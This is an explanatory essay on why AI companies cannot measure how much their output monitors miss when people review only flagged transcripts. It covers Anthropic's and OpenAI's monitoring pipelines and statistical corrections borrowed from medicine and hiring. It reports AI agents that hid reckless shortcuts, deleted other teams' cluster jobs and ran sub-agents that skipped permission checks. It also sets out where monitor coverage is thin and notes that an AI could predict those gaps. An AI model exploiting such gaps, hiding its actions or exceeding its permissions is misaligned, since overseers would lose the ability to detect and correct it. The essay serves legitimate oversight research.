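# Estimating what an AI monitor misses when people review only flagged outputs

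## How outputs pass through filters to human reviewers

AI companies run automated monitors that read a model's outputs, or the full transcripts of its work, and flag the suspicious ones. Some monitors look for users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. Others look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as an AI agent sabotaging the research it should be helping with. People then review a small share of what the monitor flags and can tell whether those flags were right. Hardly anyone reads the outputs the monitor did not flag, so the company does not find out how many were harmful.

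The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor fails to flag. It matters because developers cite monitoring as evidence that a model is safe enough to use, and a monitor with a high miss rate is weak evidence. Employers have a similar problem because they see how their hires perform but not how rejected applicants would have performed. Personnel researchers and econometricians have worked for decades on corrections for this kind of missing data. Whether those corrections help with an AI monitor depends on how outputs reach reviewers.

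### Why companies screen in stages

AI models produce far too much text for people to read. In a September 2026 assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic described searching roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the real internet during testing. At one minute per transcript, one person working full-time would need about 4,000 years to read them all. Anthropic first scanned all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. This left 9.2 million, about 2% of the total, which its model Claude then reviewed.

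The filters run in sequence because a capable model makes a better monitor than a small one but costs more to run on each transcript. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a safeguard against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) that uses two classifiers. A lightweight one screens every exchange, and a more accurate and expensive one evaluates only the exchanges that the first one flags. The lightweight classifier can flag liberally because its flags lead only to a closer look. If they led straight to refusals, many users would have innocent questions refused.

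Harm is also rare, so having people read outputs at random is a poor use of time even where it is possible. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless shortcuts, and that very occasionally it was dishonest about them or tried to make them harder to notice. Anthropic estimated that this dishonesty occurred in less than 0.0002% of completions (individual stretches of text from the model), or fewer than 2 in a million. Someone who read 1,000 random completions a day would need about 500 days or longer to find one. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own monitoring pipeline, so it leaves out whatever the pipeline missed.

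Reviewers also pay less attention when harmful outputs are rare. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually asks the user to approve commands that are not on the user's permitted list. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic judged this check to be weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because users stop looking carefully when nearly all the commands they see are harmless.

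### The path of one transcript

Suppose an employee of an AI company asks a coding agent to free up space on a shared computing cluster, and the agent deletes jobs that belong to another team. The software that lets the agent run commands (its scaffold) records each command and the agent's written reasoning in a transcript, also called a trajectory.

A monitor may read the transcript some time later. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, calls this offline monitoring because the action has already happened when the monitor reads about it. The monitor may never see the transcript, because many companies' monitors read only a sample of some kinds of traffic.

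Transcripts that the monitor flags go to another filter, which removes common false alarms. A tool may then summarise each remaining transcript for a researcher, who reads the summary and perhaps the transcript itself. If the researcher is worried, they tell colleagues, who decide how much effort to put into an investigation.

Each filter in such a sequence is a stage, and each later stage receives only what the previous one passed on. An unflagged output is one that stage one did not flag, either because it found nothing or because it never checked the output. A discard is an output that stage one flagged but a later stage dropped before human review. An output can be a single reply or a whole transcript, depending on what the monitor judges, so two figures may not be comparable if one counts replies and the other counts transcripts.

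The deleted jobs resemble a real case. Anthropic's April update mentions two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted cluster jobs in bulk. Stage one flagged both, but the pipeline surfaced neither to a reviewer. Anthropic thought this was probably because its second stage concentrated on high-risk behaviour, and added that it would have liked such cases to reach reviewers. Both incidents were therefore discards. They were also harmful outputs, which here means outputs that a fully informed reviewer would say the monitor should have flagged, whether or not they were malicious.

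### The error rates and a running example

Recall is the share of harmful outputs that a filter catches. Stage recall describes one stage, and end-to-end recall describes the whole pipeline up to the reviewer. The miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, and the base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful.

The miss rate of stage one is the number of harmful unflagged outputs divided by the number of all harmful outputs. It is easy to confuse with the rate of harm among unflagged outputs. That rate has the same numerator, but its denominator is the number of all unflagged outputs, which is usually thousands of times larger.

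Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs. Stage one checks them all and flags 10,000. Stage two forwards 200 of those to human reviewers, who make no mistakes and confirm 40 as harmful. The company knows all of these numbers, but not how many harmful outputs are among the 9,800 that stage two discarded or the 990,000 that stage one did not flag. The table gives two possibilities, World A and World B.

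| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs that reviewers confirm | 40 | 40 |
| Harmful outputs among the 9,800 discards | 10 | 60 |
| Harmful outputs among the 990,000 unflagged | 50 | 900 |
| All harmful outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Stage-one recall | 50% | 10% |
| Stage-two recall | 80% | 40% |
| End-to-end recall | 40% | 4% |
| End-to-end miss rate | 60% | 96% |
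| Precision of stage one | 0.5% | 1% |
| Precision of what reviewers receive | 20% | 20% |
| Rate of harm among unflagged outputs | 0.005% | 0.09% |

In both worlds, the reviewers read 200 outputs, 40 of which are harmful. But the pipeline catches 40% of all harmful outputs in World A and 4% in World B.

In World B the company could truthfully announce that more than 99.9% of the outputs its monitor passed were harmless. This sounds like a good monitor, but stage one missed 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs. The two statements fit together because of how the quantities relate:

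rate of harm among unflagged outputs = base rate × stage-one miss rate ÷ share of outputs left unflagged

For World B this comes to 0.001 × 0.9 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.0009. This figure looks reassuring almost entirely because harm is rare. When the base rate is tiny, the result is tiny whatever the miss rate. A monitor that flagged nothing in World B would leave a harm rate of 0.1% among its unflagged outputs, compared with 0.09% for the monitor in the example.

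Precision can also mislead. Stage one's precision is twice as high in World B as in World A, though its recall is only a fifth as high. Harmful outputs are ten times as common in World B, so stage one flags more of them even though it misses a larger share.

### Stage recalls multiply

End-to-end recall is the product of the stage recalls. In World A, stage one flags 50 of 100 harmful outputs and stage two forwards 40 of those 50, so the pipeline's recall is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In World B it is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. A pipeline's recall can't exceed that of its weakest stage, and it can be well below that even when every stage is good. Three stages in sequence, each with 90% recall, have a combined recall of about 73%.

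The multiplication requires stage two's recall to be measured on the harmful outputs that stage one flagged, but it does not require the stages to make their mistakes independently. If a company tests stage two on some other collection of harmful transcripts, the product can be wrong. Harmful outputs that stage one flags are probably more blatant than average, and stage two may catch them more easily than those in a fresh collection, so the product would understate the pipeline's recall. The product could also overstate it, for instance if stage two tends to discard the kinds of harmful output that stage one is good at finding.

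If a monitor reads only part of the traffic, end-to-end recall must also be multiplied by coverage. If stage one in World A read a random quarter of the outputs and did as well on those as before, end-to-end recall would fall to 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%. In its April update, Anthropic similarly compared the gap in its monitoring of agent traffic to a fixed reduction in recall. That comparison holds only if harmful behaviour is no more common in unmonitored traffic than in monitored traffic. If a model misbehaved mainly in unmonitored traffic, recall would fall by much more than the missing share of coverage suggests. Anthropic conceded that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps, though it thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them competently.

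GovAI criticised the companies' public reporting on these grounds. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flag test transcripts that contain harmful behaviour, but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. GovAI asked companies to publish the fraction of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, the fraction of test attacks that reach human review, and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying these three fractions would give an estimate of how often the whole process, including human review, catches an attack, provided that the test attacks resemble real ones.

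### Anthropic's pipeline

GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about their offline monitoring. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* describes the company's pipeline for Claude Code as of February 2026. In the first stage, a supervisor model, Claude Opus 4.5, looked for misaligned actions. The monitoring covered more than 90% of employees. The rest had opted out, for example because they worked with user data that needed stronger privacy protection than the monitor could provide.

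For the employees it covered, the supervisor ran on at least 10% of code edits and of bash commands (text commands to the computer's operating system). Each time it ran, it also read all the earlier actions in the trajectory, so its real coverage was higher. If each edit or command independently had a 10% chance of triggering the supervisor, an action followed by 20 more edits or commands would have about an 89% chance of being read at some point. The last action in a session would have only a 10% chance.

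The supervisor produced on the order of 10,000 positives a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common sources of false positives, and a tool that used the same model summarised what was left. A researcher then read the summaries and around 20 full transcripts a week, or about one transcript for every 500 positives. Anthropic measured the supervisor's recall on test transcripts but did not test the filter, so one of the two factors needed to calculate overall recall is unknown.

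By April the company had a broader system with two kinds of monitor. A completion-only monitor reads what the model wrote, including its extended thinking, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A prompt-and-completion monitor also reads the material that the model was responding to. Anthropic kept nearly the same layout in its August 2026 Risk Report, a 186-page document that covers February to July. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), listed the coverage for each type of internal traffic:

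| Type of traffic | Monitor | Share that the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from common agent scaffolds | Completion-only (Opus 4.6) | All |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion-only (Opus 4.6) | 5% |
| Tool calls with real effects, from common coding scaffolds | Prompt-and-completion (Opus 4.8) | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt-and-completion (Opus 4.8) | 0.2% |
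| Everything else | Prompt-and-completion (Opus 4.8) | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These percentages are per model call, and a long session consists of many calls. About half of the text from agent scaffolds reaches the prompt-and-completion monitor at some point. Repeated calls increase coverage much less in the 0.2% row. If each call independently had a 0.2% chance of reaching the monitor, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one call in a 100-call session reached it.

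The April update gives better figures for the steps after that. The completion-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read. The prompt-and-completion monitor flagged 0.3% at first, and about 1% once Anthropic let it reason in writing before giving a verdict. Stage one in the running example also flags 1%, so it is realistic in this respect. Everything the completion-only monitor flags goes to the prompt-and-completion monitor, and a second stage then drops 95% of what the prompt-and-completion monitor flags. A summarising tool brings around 30 transcript summaries a week to a researcher's attention, and researchers review on the order of 50 trajectories a week by hand. The August report also gives about 50 for the manual reviews.

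Anthropic also said that it regularly changes the filters in the second stage without checking how the changes affect recall. Any measurement of that stage could therefore go out of date within weeks, and nobody outside the company could tell.

Some incidents have occurred where monitoring coverage was low or absent. According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" happened on traffic that the monitors sampled at 0.2%. In another incident, an agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster. Neither the agent nor its sub-agents were under offline monitoring, and staff learned of them only from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

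The table describes the system before some later changes. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. With wider coverage, stage one can flag more harmful outputs. But if researchers keep reading about 50 trajectories a week, the later filters will have to drop a larger share of the flags.

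### OpenAI's pipeline

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents, which the company described in March 2026, relies much less on sampling. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside its coverage, mainly in bespoke or local setups, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The monitor, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, has access to the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts staff to suspicious cases. People review only interactions that look problematic, which OpenAI considers a privacy advantage because it limits how much of their colleagues' work they have to read.

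The monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which is fewer than one in 10,000, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

This alert rate and the 1% that Anthropic's monitors flag don't show which company's agents behave better, because they count different things. Anthropic's figure includes everything that stage one flags, most of which the second stage then drops as false alarms, while OpenAI's includes only alerts above a certain severity. The two systems also miss harmful outputs at different points. At Anthropic, an output can escape because no monitor sampled it, because the monitor that checked it did not flag it, or because a later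 filter dropped it. OpenAI's coverage is above 99.9%, so it misses very few harmful outputs through sampling. Most of its misses should be transcripts that the monitor checked but rated too low, which full coverage does not prevent.

OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure false-negative rates (how often the monitor fails to flag a harmful output) on open-ended real-world traffic, and that doing so would take more targeted evaluations and more deliberate attacks on the monitor. Until then, five months without an alert at the highest level could mean either that no agent schemed or that one did and the monitor missed it.

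## Why reviewed flags cannot reveal the miss rate

To calculate recall, a company needs to know how many harmful outputs its monitor flagged and how many it missed. Reviewers see only flagged outputs, so the company can't calculate recall from review alone unless it can infer the number missed from the harmful outputs reviewers found.

Reviewed flags cannot reveal the miss rate because different miss rates can produce the same review records. In World A and World B of the running example, reviewers end up with identical records, though end-to-end recall is 40% in one and 4% in the other. Any method that estimates recall from these records must give the same estimate for both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

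Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the kind available would determine it. Recall is not identified here, so more data of the same kind would not reveal it. If the model produced 100 times as many outputs, reviewers in both worlds would read 20,000 flagged outputs and confirm 4,000 as harmful. Recall would still be 40% in one world and 4% in the other.

Starting with an informed guess does not help either. Suppose staff initially think the two worlds are equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, evidence shifts those odds only if it is more probable in one world than in the other. Forty confirmed outputs out of 200 are equally probable in both, so the odds do not change, no matter how long the reviewers work.

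Reading all 10,000 flags would distinguish World A from World B, because reviewers would find 50 harmful outputs in the first and 100 in the second. But it would not reveal stage-one recall. Suppose that in World C, stage one flags the same 50 harmful outputs as in World A but misses another 950. Reviewers who read every flag would find 50 harmful outputs in both worlds, even though stage-one recall is 50% in World A and 5% in World C.

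The company could calculate the monitor's recall if it knew the base rate from another source. If it knew that 100 outputs were harmful and the monitor had flagged 50 of them, recall would be 50%. But companies tend to estimate base rates from their monitors' own flags, as Anthropic did for dishonesty in Claude Mythos Preview, and those estimates leave out whatever the monitors missed.

### The term that is missing from the formula

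Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. A biopsy or another invasive procedure may be the only sure way to tell whether someone has a disease, and doctors are reluctant to order one after a negative screening test, so they check mostly the positives. When a test's result determines which cases people check, the resulting error in the test's estimated accuracy is called verification bias.

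The error can be large. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives the example of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, and a test that detects 80 of the 100 and gives 90 false alarms. If doctors check all 170 positives but only a tenth of the 830 negatives, they will find about 2 of the 20 ill people the test missed. Based on the checked cases alone, the test would seem to have caught 80 of 82 ill people, or 98%, when its true recall is 80%.

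The biostatisticians Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It starts from Bayes' rule, which for a monitor gives:

recall = precision × share flagged ÷ (precision × share flagged + rate of harm among unflagged outputs × share unflagged)

To use the formula, a company estimates each of these quantities from counts. Suppose there are n₁ flagged outputs and n₀ unflagged ones. Reviewers check some of the flagged outputs and find s₁ harmful and r₁ harmless. They also check some of the unflagged outputs and find s₀ harmful and r₀ harmless. The estimate is:

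recall ≈ n₁ × s₁/(s₁ + r₁) ÷ [n₁ × s₁/(s₁ + r₁) + n₀ × s₀/(s₀ + r₀)]

In Alonzo's example, doctors checked 83 of the 830 negatives and found that 2 were ill. At that rate, all 830 would include 830 × 2/83 = 20 missed cases. The estimated recall is therefore 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80%, which matches the true recall.

Alonzo also applies the formula to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, in which doctors used a stress echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart under exertion) to look for coronary artery disease. Only 78 of the patients also received a definitive test: 62.5% of those with a positive echocardiogram and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among these 78 patients, the echocardiogram had detected 43 of 58 cases, or 74.1%, but the formula corrected this figure to 24.0%.

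If an AI company reviews only flagged outputs, s₀ and r₀ are both zero. The company can fill in every other part of the formula, but s₀/(s₀ + r₀) is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the company leaves the term out, the formula gives a recall of 100% for any monitor that has ever flagged anything harmful. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged outputs would supply the missing term, and some statistical models replace it with an assumption.

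The answer depends heavily on that term. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives examples in which doctors biopsy 40 people with normal imaging results. The corrected recall is 100% if none of the 40 is ill, 87% if one is, and 57% if five are.

Harmful outputs are much rarer among unflagged outputs than illness is in those examples, so a small sample can give a very wrong estimate. In World B, a random sample of 40 unflagged outputs has about a 96% chance of containing nothing harmful. The formula would then give a stage-one recall of 100%, when the true recall is 10%.

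### Why it matters how people choose what to check

Machine-learning researchers call a broader version of this problem selective labels. It arises when an earlier decision determines which cases' outcomes are observed. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) credit Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in 2017 and treat verification bias in medicine as closely related. Another example is an employer who doesn't know how rejected applicants would have performed.

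Whether a correction works depends on how people chose which cases to check. Statisticians call labels "missing at random" if the chance that people check a case depends only on recorded information. Despite the name, the choice can be far from random. For example, a company might randomly select and read one in 100 of its unflagged sessions that lasted over an hour and one in 10,000 of the shorter ones. Long sessions would be overrepresented, but the company can correct for this by counting each long session it reads 100 times and each short one 10,000 times. This works because it records how long each session lasted and reads a fair sample within each group.

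No such adjustment is possible if a session's chance of being checked depends on whether it was harmful, even after accounting for everything in the records. Statisticians call this kind of selection nonignorable. It is normal when a company learns of misses by accident. For example, damage led Anthropic's staff to discover the agent that had deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster, and a harmless session would not have caused any.

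The formula can then be badly wrong. Suppose that in World A, complaints lead staff to read 10 unflagged outputs, and 8 are harmful. If the company treated the 10 as a fair sample, it would conclude that 80% of its 990,000 unflagged outputs, or 792,000, were harmful, when the true number is 50. It would estimate stage-one recall at less than 0.01%.

The formula can be extended to cases like this. Alonzo describes a version by Zhou that requires the user to know how much more likely a harmful case is to be checked than a harmless one with the same test result. People rarely know this in practice. Kosinski and Barnhart, in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003), wrote that adjustments for nonignorable checking involve "ultimately uncheckable assumptions".

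Selective checking can also make a relationship appear reversed. Schubert and colleagues studied AI models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to find patients with blocked coronary arteries. Doctors confirm a blockage by threading a catheter into the heart, which they do only for some patients. They may do it because of an alarming ECG alone, but a patient with a normal ECG usually gets the procedure only if something else is worrying, such as severe symptoms or a bad blood test. Among patients who had the procedure, those with normal ECGs can therefore have a high chance of disease, and a model trained on this group may learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease.

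The researchers trained three models to predict which catheterised patients would go on to have a stent or bypass surgery. They measured performance by the chance that a model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterised patients, but only between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing. Part of this drop may come from using a different outcome for the untested patients. Nobody had examined their arteries, so the researchers had to use serious heart events in the next 30 days instead. But a calculation with known probabilities, which didn't change the outcome, produced the same kind of failure.

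The same problem could arise in AI monitoring. Anthropic's completion-only monitor does not receive what the model was responding to, but later filters do. An output that looks innocuous on its own will therefore reach a reviewer mainly when its context is alarming. If the company studied only reviewed outputs, it could conclude that innocuous-looking text was a warning sign, which would be false for the outputs nobody reviewed.

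### Why a cut-off leaves nothing to compare

Flagging every output above a fixed score may not avoid these difficulties, even when the labels are missing at random. Suppose a monitor scores each output from 0 to 100 and flags those above 80, and reviewers read all the flags. The labels are missing at random because the score alone determines which outputs reviewers read, and the company records the score.

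Corrections that assume the data are missing at random still fail, even though the assumption is true. It means that checked and unchecked outputs with the same recorded features have the same rate of harm. When people have checked some of the outputs with those features, the company can use them to estimate the rate for the rest. But nobody checks outputs that score below 80, so the company can't estimate their rate of harm this way.

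The weighting method Alonzo describes has the same problem. It weights each checked case by one divided by its chance of being checked, so an output with a one in 100 chance counts for 100 outputs. Outputs that score below 80 have no chance of being checked, so they never enter the calculation, and no weight on the outputs above 80 can make up for their absence.

The company could plot the rate of harm against the score above 80 and extend the curve to lower scores, but it would be guessing the curve's shape there. The rate of harm might fall smoothly to almost nothing below 80, or it might level off because some kinds of harmful output resemble ordinary output and get low scores. Both curves can fit the reviewed flags equally well.

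### What reviewed flags do establish

Reviewing flags does measure precision. In Alonzo's example of 1,000 people, 47% of those who test positive are ill, and doctors get that figure whether they check all the negatives or only a tenth of them. Precision depends only on the flagged cases, so missing information about the others cannot distort it.

Reviewers can estimate a monitor's precision from the flags they read only if those flags are a fair selection. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a medical test's predictive values, which include precision, are unbiased if the test result alone determined who was checked, but not if other information about the patient also influenced the choice. In the running example, stage two picks 200 of the 10,000 flags based on their content. Of those 200, 20% are harmful, but stage one's precision is 0.5% in World A and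 1% in World B. To measure stage one's precision, the company would have to read all of its flags or a random sample of them.

Review can also show which of two monitors has the higher recall, and by what ratio. Pepe and Alonzo worked out the statistics of such comparisons for cancer screening in 2001. Suppose a company runs a new monitor on the same outputs as stage one, and reviewers read everything that either monitor flags. They find that stage one flagged 50 harmful outputs and the new monitor flagged 80. Each monitor's recall is its count divided by the total number of harmful outputs. That total is unknown, but it is the same for both monitors, so it cancels out and the new monitor's recall is 1.6 times as high. If there are 100 harmful outputs, as in World A, the recalls are 50% and 80%. If there are 1,000, as in World C, they are 5% and 8%.

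Pepe and Alonzo compared this with case-control studies, in which researchers recruit a group of people with a disease and a group without it. Such a study can show that smokers have a higher risk than non-smokers, but it cannot measure either group's risk, because the researchers decided how many sick people to include.

*A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* describes the standard arrangement for this comparison, in which everyone takes both tests and anyone who is positive on either gets the definitive test. In Anthropic's pipeline, by contrast, reviewers would not see a harmful output that the completion-only monitor flagged but the prompt-and-completion monitor then cleared, so the reviewed cases cannot show which monitor has the higher recall.

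Companies sometimes publish a figure that looks like recall but uses another monitor's flags as ground truth. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

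The 78% would be self-assessment's recall if the stronger classifier flagged all the harmful conversations and no others. Suppose the classifier's flags are all correct but it finds only half of the harmful conversations. Self-assessment then catches 78% of that half, which is 39% of the total. It might catch none of the other half or all of it, so its recall could be from 39% to 89%. This is a practical concern, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

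### Worst-case bounds

Even when the data do not identify recall, they may rule out some values. Kosinski and Barnhart consider every possible number of ill people among the unchecked cases, from none to all, separately for positives and negatives, and calculate the test's error rates each time. The results form what they call a test ignorance region, which contains every combination of error rates consistent with the data.

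For the patients with chest pain, this method allows a recall anywhere from about 10% to 83%. The corrected estimate is among the results it allows. The uncorrected estimate includes one figure for recall and another for the test's performance on healthy patients, and no assumption about the unchecked patients could make both true.

For the company in the running example, the region is almost useless. End-to-end recall is 100% if none of the unread outputs is harmful, and 40 out of 999,840, or 0.004%, if all of them are. The reviewed flags cannot rule out the second case, even though it is absurd.

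The upper limit becomes more informative once the company confirms some misses. Guan and Zhou (2026) worked out a similar limit for basketball referees in *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*. After close games, the NBA publishes a review of the last two minutes that covers every call, but only those non-calls that the reviewers consider important to the outcome. A called foul is like a flagged output, and an uncalled foul is like a harmful output that the monitor didn't flag.

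In 223 games from the 2015–16 season, the reviewers judged 591 foul calls correct and 47 incorrect, a precision of about 93%. They also listed 170 fouls that the referees had missed. If that list is complete, the referees called 591 of 761 fouls, or 77.7%. If the reviewers left out any missed fouls, the true share is lower, so 77.7% is an upper limit for these games. Applying the limit to other games adds sampling error. The limit requires no model of how referees or reviewers behave, only that the league reviews every call.

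How far below the limit the true share lies depends on how many missed fouls the reviewers listed. If they listed a fraction κ of them, the share called is 591 ÷ (591 + 170/κ):

| Share of missed fouls that the reviewers listed | Share of all fouls that the referees called |
|---|---|
| 100% | 77.7% |
| 80% | 73.6% |
| 60% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 58.2% |
| 30% | 51.1% |

The data give no useful lower limit on the share of fouls that referees called. If every uncalled close contact between opponents had been a foul, that share would be 2.4%. Guan and Zhou also tried a less extreme assumption, that among plays with a similar likelihood of being called, reviewers listed missed fouls in proportion to correct non-calls. The share was then between 14% and 58%, depending on a quantity that the data do not determine. All these figures depend on treating the league's own judgement as the truth. The reviewers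 marked a non-call as wrong only on clear video evidence, so some fouls under the rulebook may not be counted.

An AI company can calculate the same limit for its whole pipeline, because reviewers judge everything that reaches them. If the company in the running example learned of 10 harmful outputs that had never reached a reviewer, its end-to-end recall could be at most 40 out of 50, or 80%. But this limit would be far above the true recall if the company found only a few of its misses. In World B, 960 harmful outputs never reach a reviewer, so a company that had found 10 of them would calculate a limit of 80% when its true recall was 4%.

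### High precision with a miss rate above one half

Few datasets can show how often a monitor with accurate flags misses many cases in practice, because few include the correct answers for unflagged cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) uses one that does. A 7-billion-parameter language model read 35,618 LinkedIn job postings and flagged those that offered remote work. Employers had also filled in a field stating whether each job was remote, so Farahat could check the postings that the model had not flagged.

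When the model labelled a job as remote, the posting's text supported the label about 95% of the time, so someone who checked only flagged postings would have been satisfied. But employers had marked 4,787 jobs as remote, and the model missed 2,637 of them, or 55%.

The precision figure is based on the text of the posting, and the miss rate on the employer's field. That field contains errors, since 86% of the postings that the model seemed to flag wrongly were remote according to their text. Some of the apparent misses may also be errors in the field, so the true miss rate could be somewhat lower. But the contrast with precision is too large for a few such errors to explain.

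Farahat's data also show how a high miss rate can look harmless when the misses are divided by the wrong total. In the tenth of postings where remote work was rarest, the model missed 44 of 60 remote jobs, a miss rate of 73%. Yet those 44 jobs were only 1.2% of the 3,536 postings it left unflagged.

The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work near the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, further down, so the misses were not a random sample of remote jobs. It missed 45% of the shortest fifth of remote postings and 63% of the longest fifth. Long postings were usually for better-paid jobs, so in otherwise similar groups the missed jobs paid about 8% more than the ones it caught.

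This made the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs nearly 40% too small. About two thirds of the error came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many. More data would not have corrected it. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, and none of the usual 95% confidence intervals included the true value.

A monitor for AI agents could have the same weakness. Agents' transcripts can be very long, with one harmful command among hundreds of ordinary ones. If the monitor overlooks single cues in long texts, the harmful transcripts it flags will be shorter and more obvious than the ones it misses. Reviewers who study the flagged transcripts would then also get a skewed picture of how the agents misbehave.

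### When the flags are lost too

The argument so far has assumed that the company at least keeps its flags, but for eleven months Anthropic did not do so for one large group of users. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from The Next Web, describes this gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 contractors generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

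Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. On these platforms, a setting intended for internal use disabled both the blocking and the logging. According to The Next Web, the system neither stored flagged exchanges nor passed them on for review. Reviewers therefore could not calculate even the classifiers' precision. End-to-end recall on this traffic was zero, however accurate the classifiers might have been, and reviewers could not distinguish the lack of flags from an absence of misuse.

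Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, in which people test a model by trying to make it misbehave. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

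Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The search supports this conclusion only to the extent that Sonnet 5 had high recall, because staff read only the transcripts it flagged. Anthropic was more worried about what the discovery implied for its other systems, and wrote of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that this was the right concern. He wrote that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would consider it quite possible that they had bypassed them entirely rather than used a jailbreak to get through.

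## Range restriction and its correction in personnel selection

Psychologists measure how well a hiring test predicts job performance by its validity, the correlation between test scores and later performance. A validity of 0 means performance does not rise or fall with the score, and a validity of 1 means the score predicts performance perfectly. An employer can calculate this correlation only for the people it hired. If it hired only people with high scores, their scores differ little, and most of the differences in their performance come from other things. The correlation is therefore lower than it would be if the employer had hired everyone who applied.

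This effect is called range restriction, and it can be large. In *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (1991), Dunbar and Linn simulated 5,000 people whose test scores and performance had a correlation of 0.60. Among the half with the highest scores, the correlation was 0.398. *Corrections for range restriction* (1981) found the same pattern in real data. Across more than 700 validity studies, validity tended to be higher where scores were more spread out.

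Psychologists have formulas that estimate a hiring test's validity among all applicants from its validity among those hired. The right formula depends on how the employer chose whom to hire. An AI company that reviews only high-scoring outputs might hope to use these formulas on its monitor.

### Hiring on the test score itself

Selection is direct when the employer hires on the score it is studying, for example by taking everyone above a cut-off. The statistician Karl Pearson worked out the correction for this case in 1903. Psychologists usually call it Thorndike's Case 2, after Robert Thorndike, who used it to select aircrew in the Second World War and described it in a report on that work, Thorndike (1947), *Problems and Techniques*. The formula is:

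corrected r = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all applicants' scores divided by that of the hired applicants' scores. If hiring did not narrow the spread, U is 1 and the formula leaves r unchanged.

The formula follows from two assumptions. Average performance rises with the score along a straight line over the whole range of applicants, and individual performance scatters around that line by the same amount at every score. If the employer hired by score alone, the line and the scatter are the same for those hired as for all applicants, and only the spread of scores differs.

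Let s be the standard deviation of scores among the people hired and p the standard deviation of their performance. The slope of the line is then rp/s, and the variance of performance around the line is p²(1 − r²). Among all applicants, the standard deviation of scores is Us. The line therefore contributes (rp/s)² × (Us)², or r²p²U², to the variance of their performance. Adding the scatter gives the total:

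variance of all applicants' performance = r²p²U² + p²(1 − r²) = p²(1 + r²(U² − 1))

A correlation equals the slope times the standard deviation of scores, divided by the standard deviation of performance. For all applicants, this is rpU ÷ (p√(1 + r²(U² − 1))). The p cancels, which leaves the formula rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

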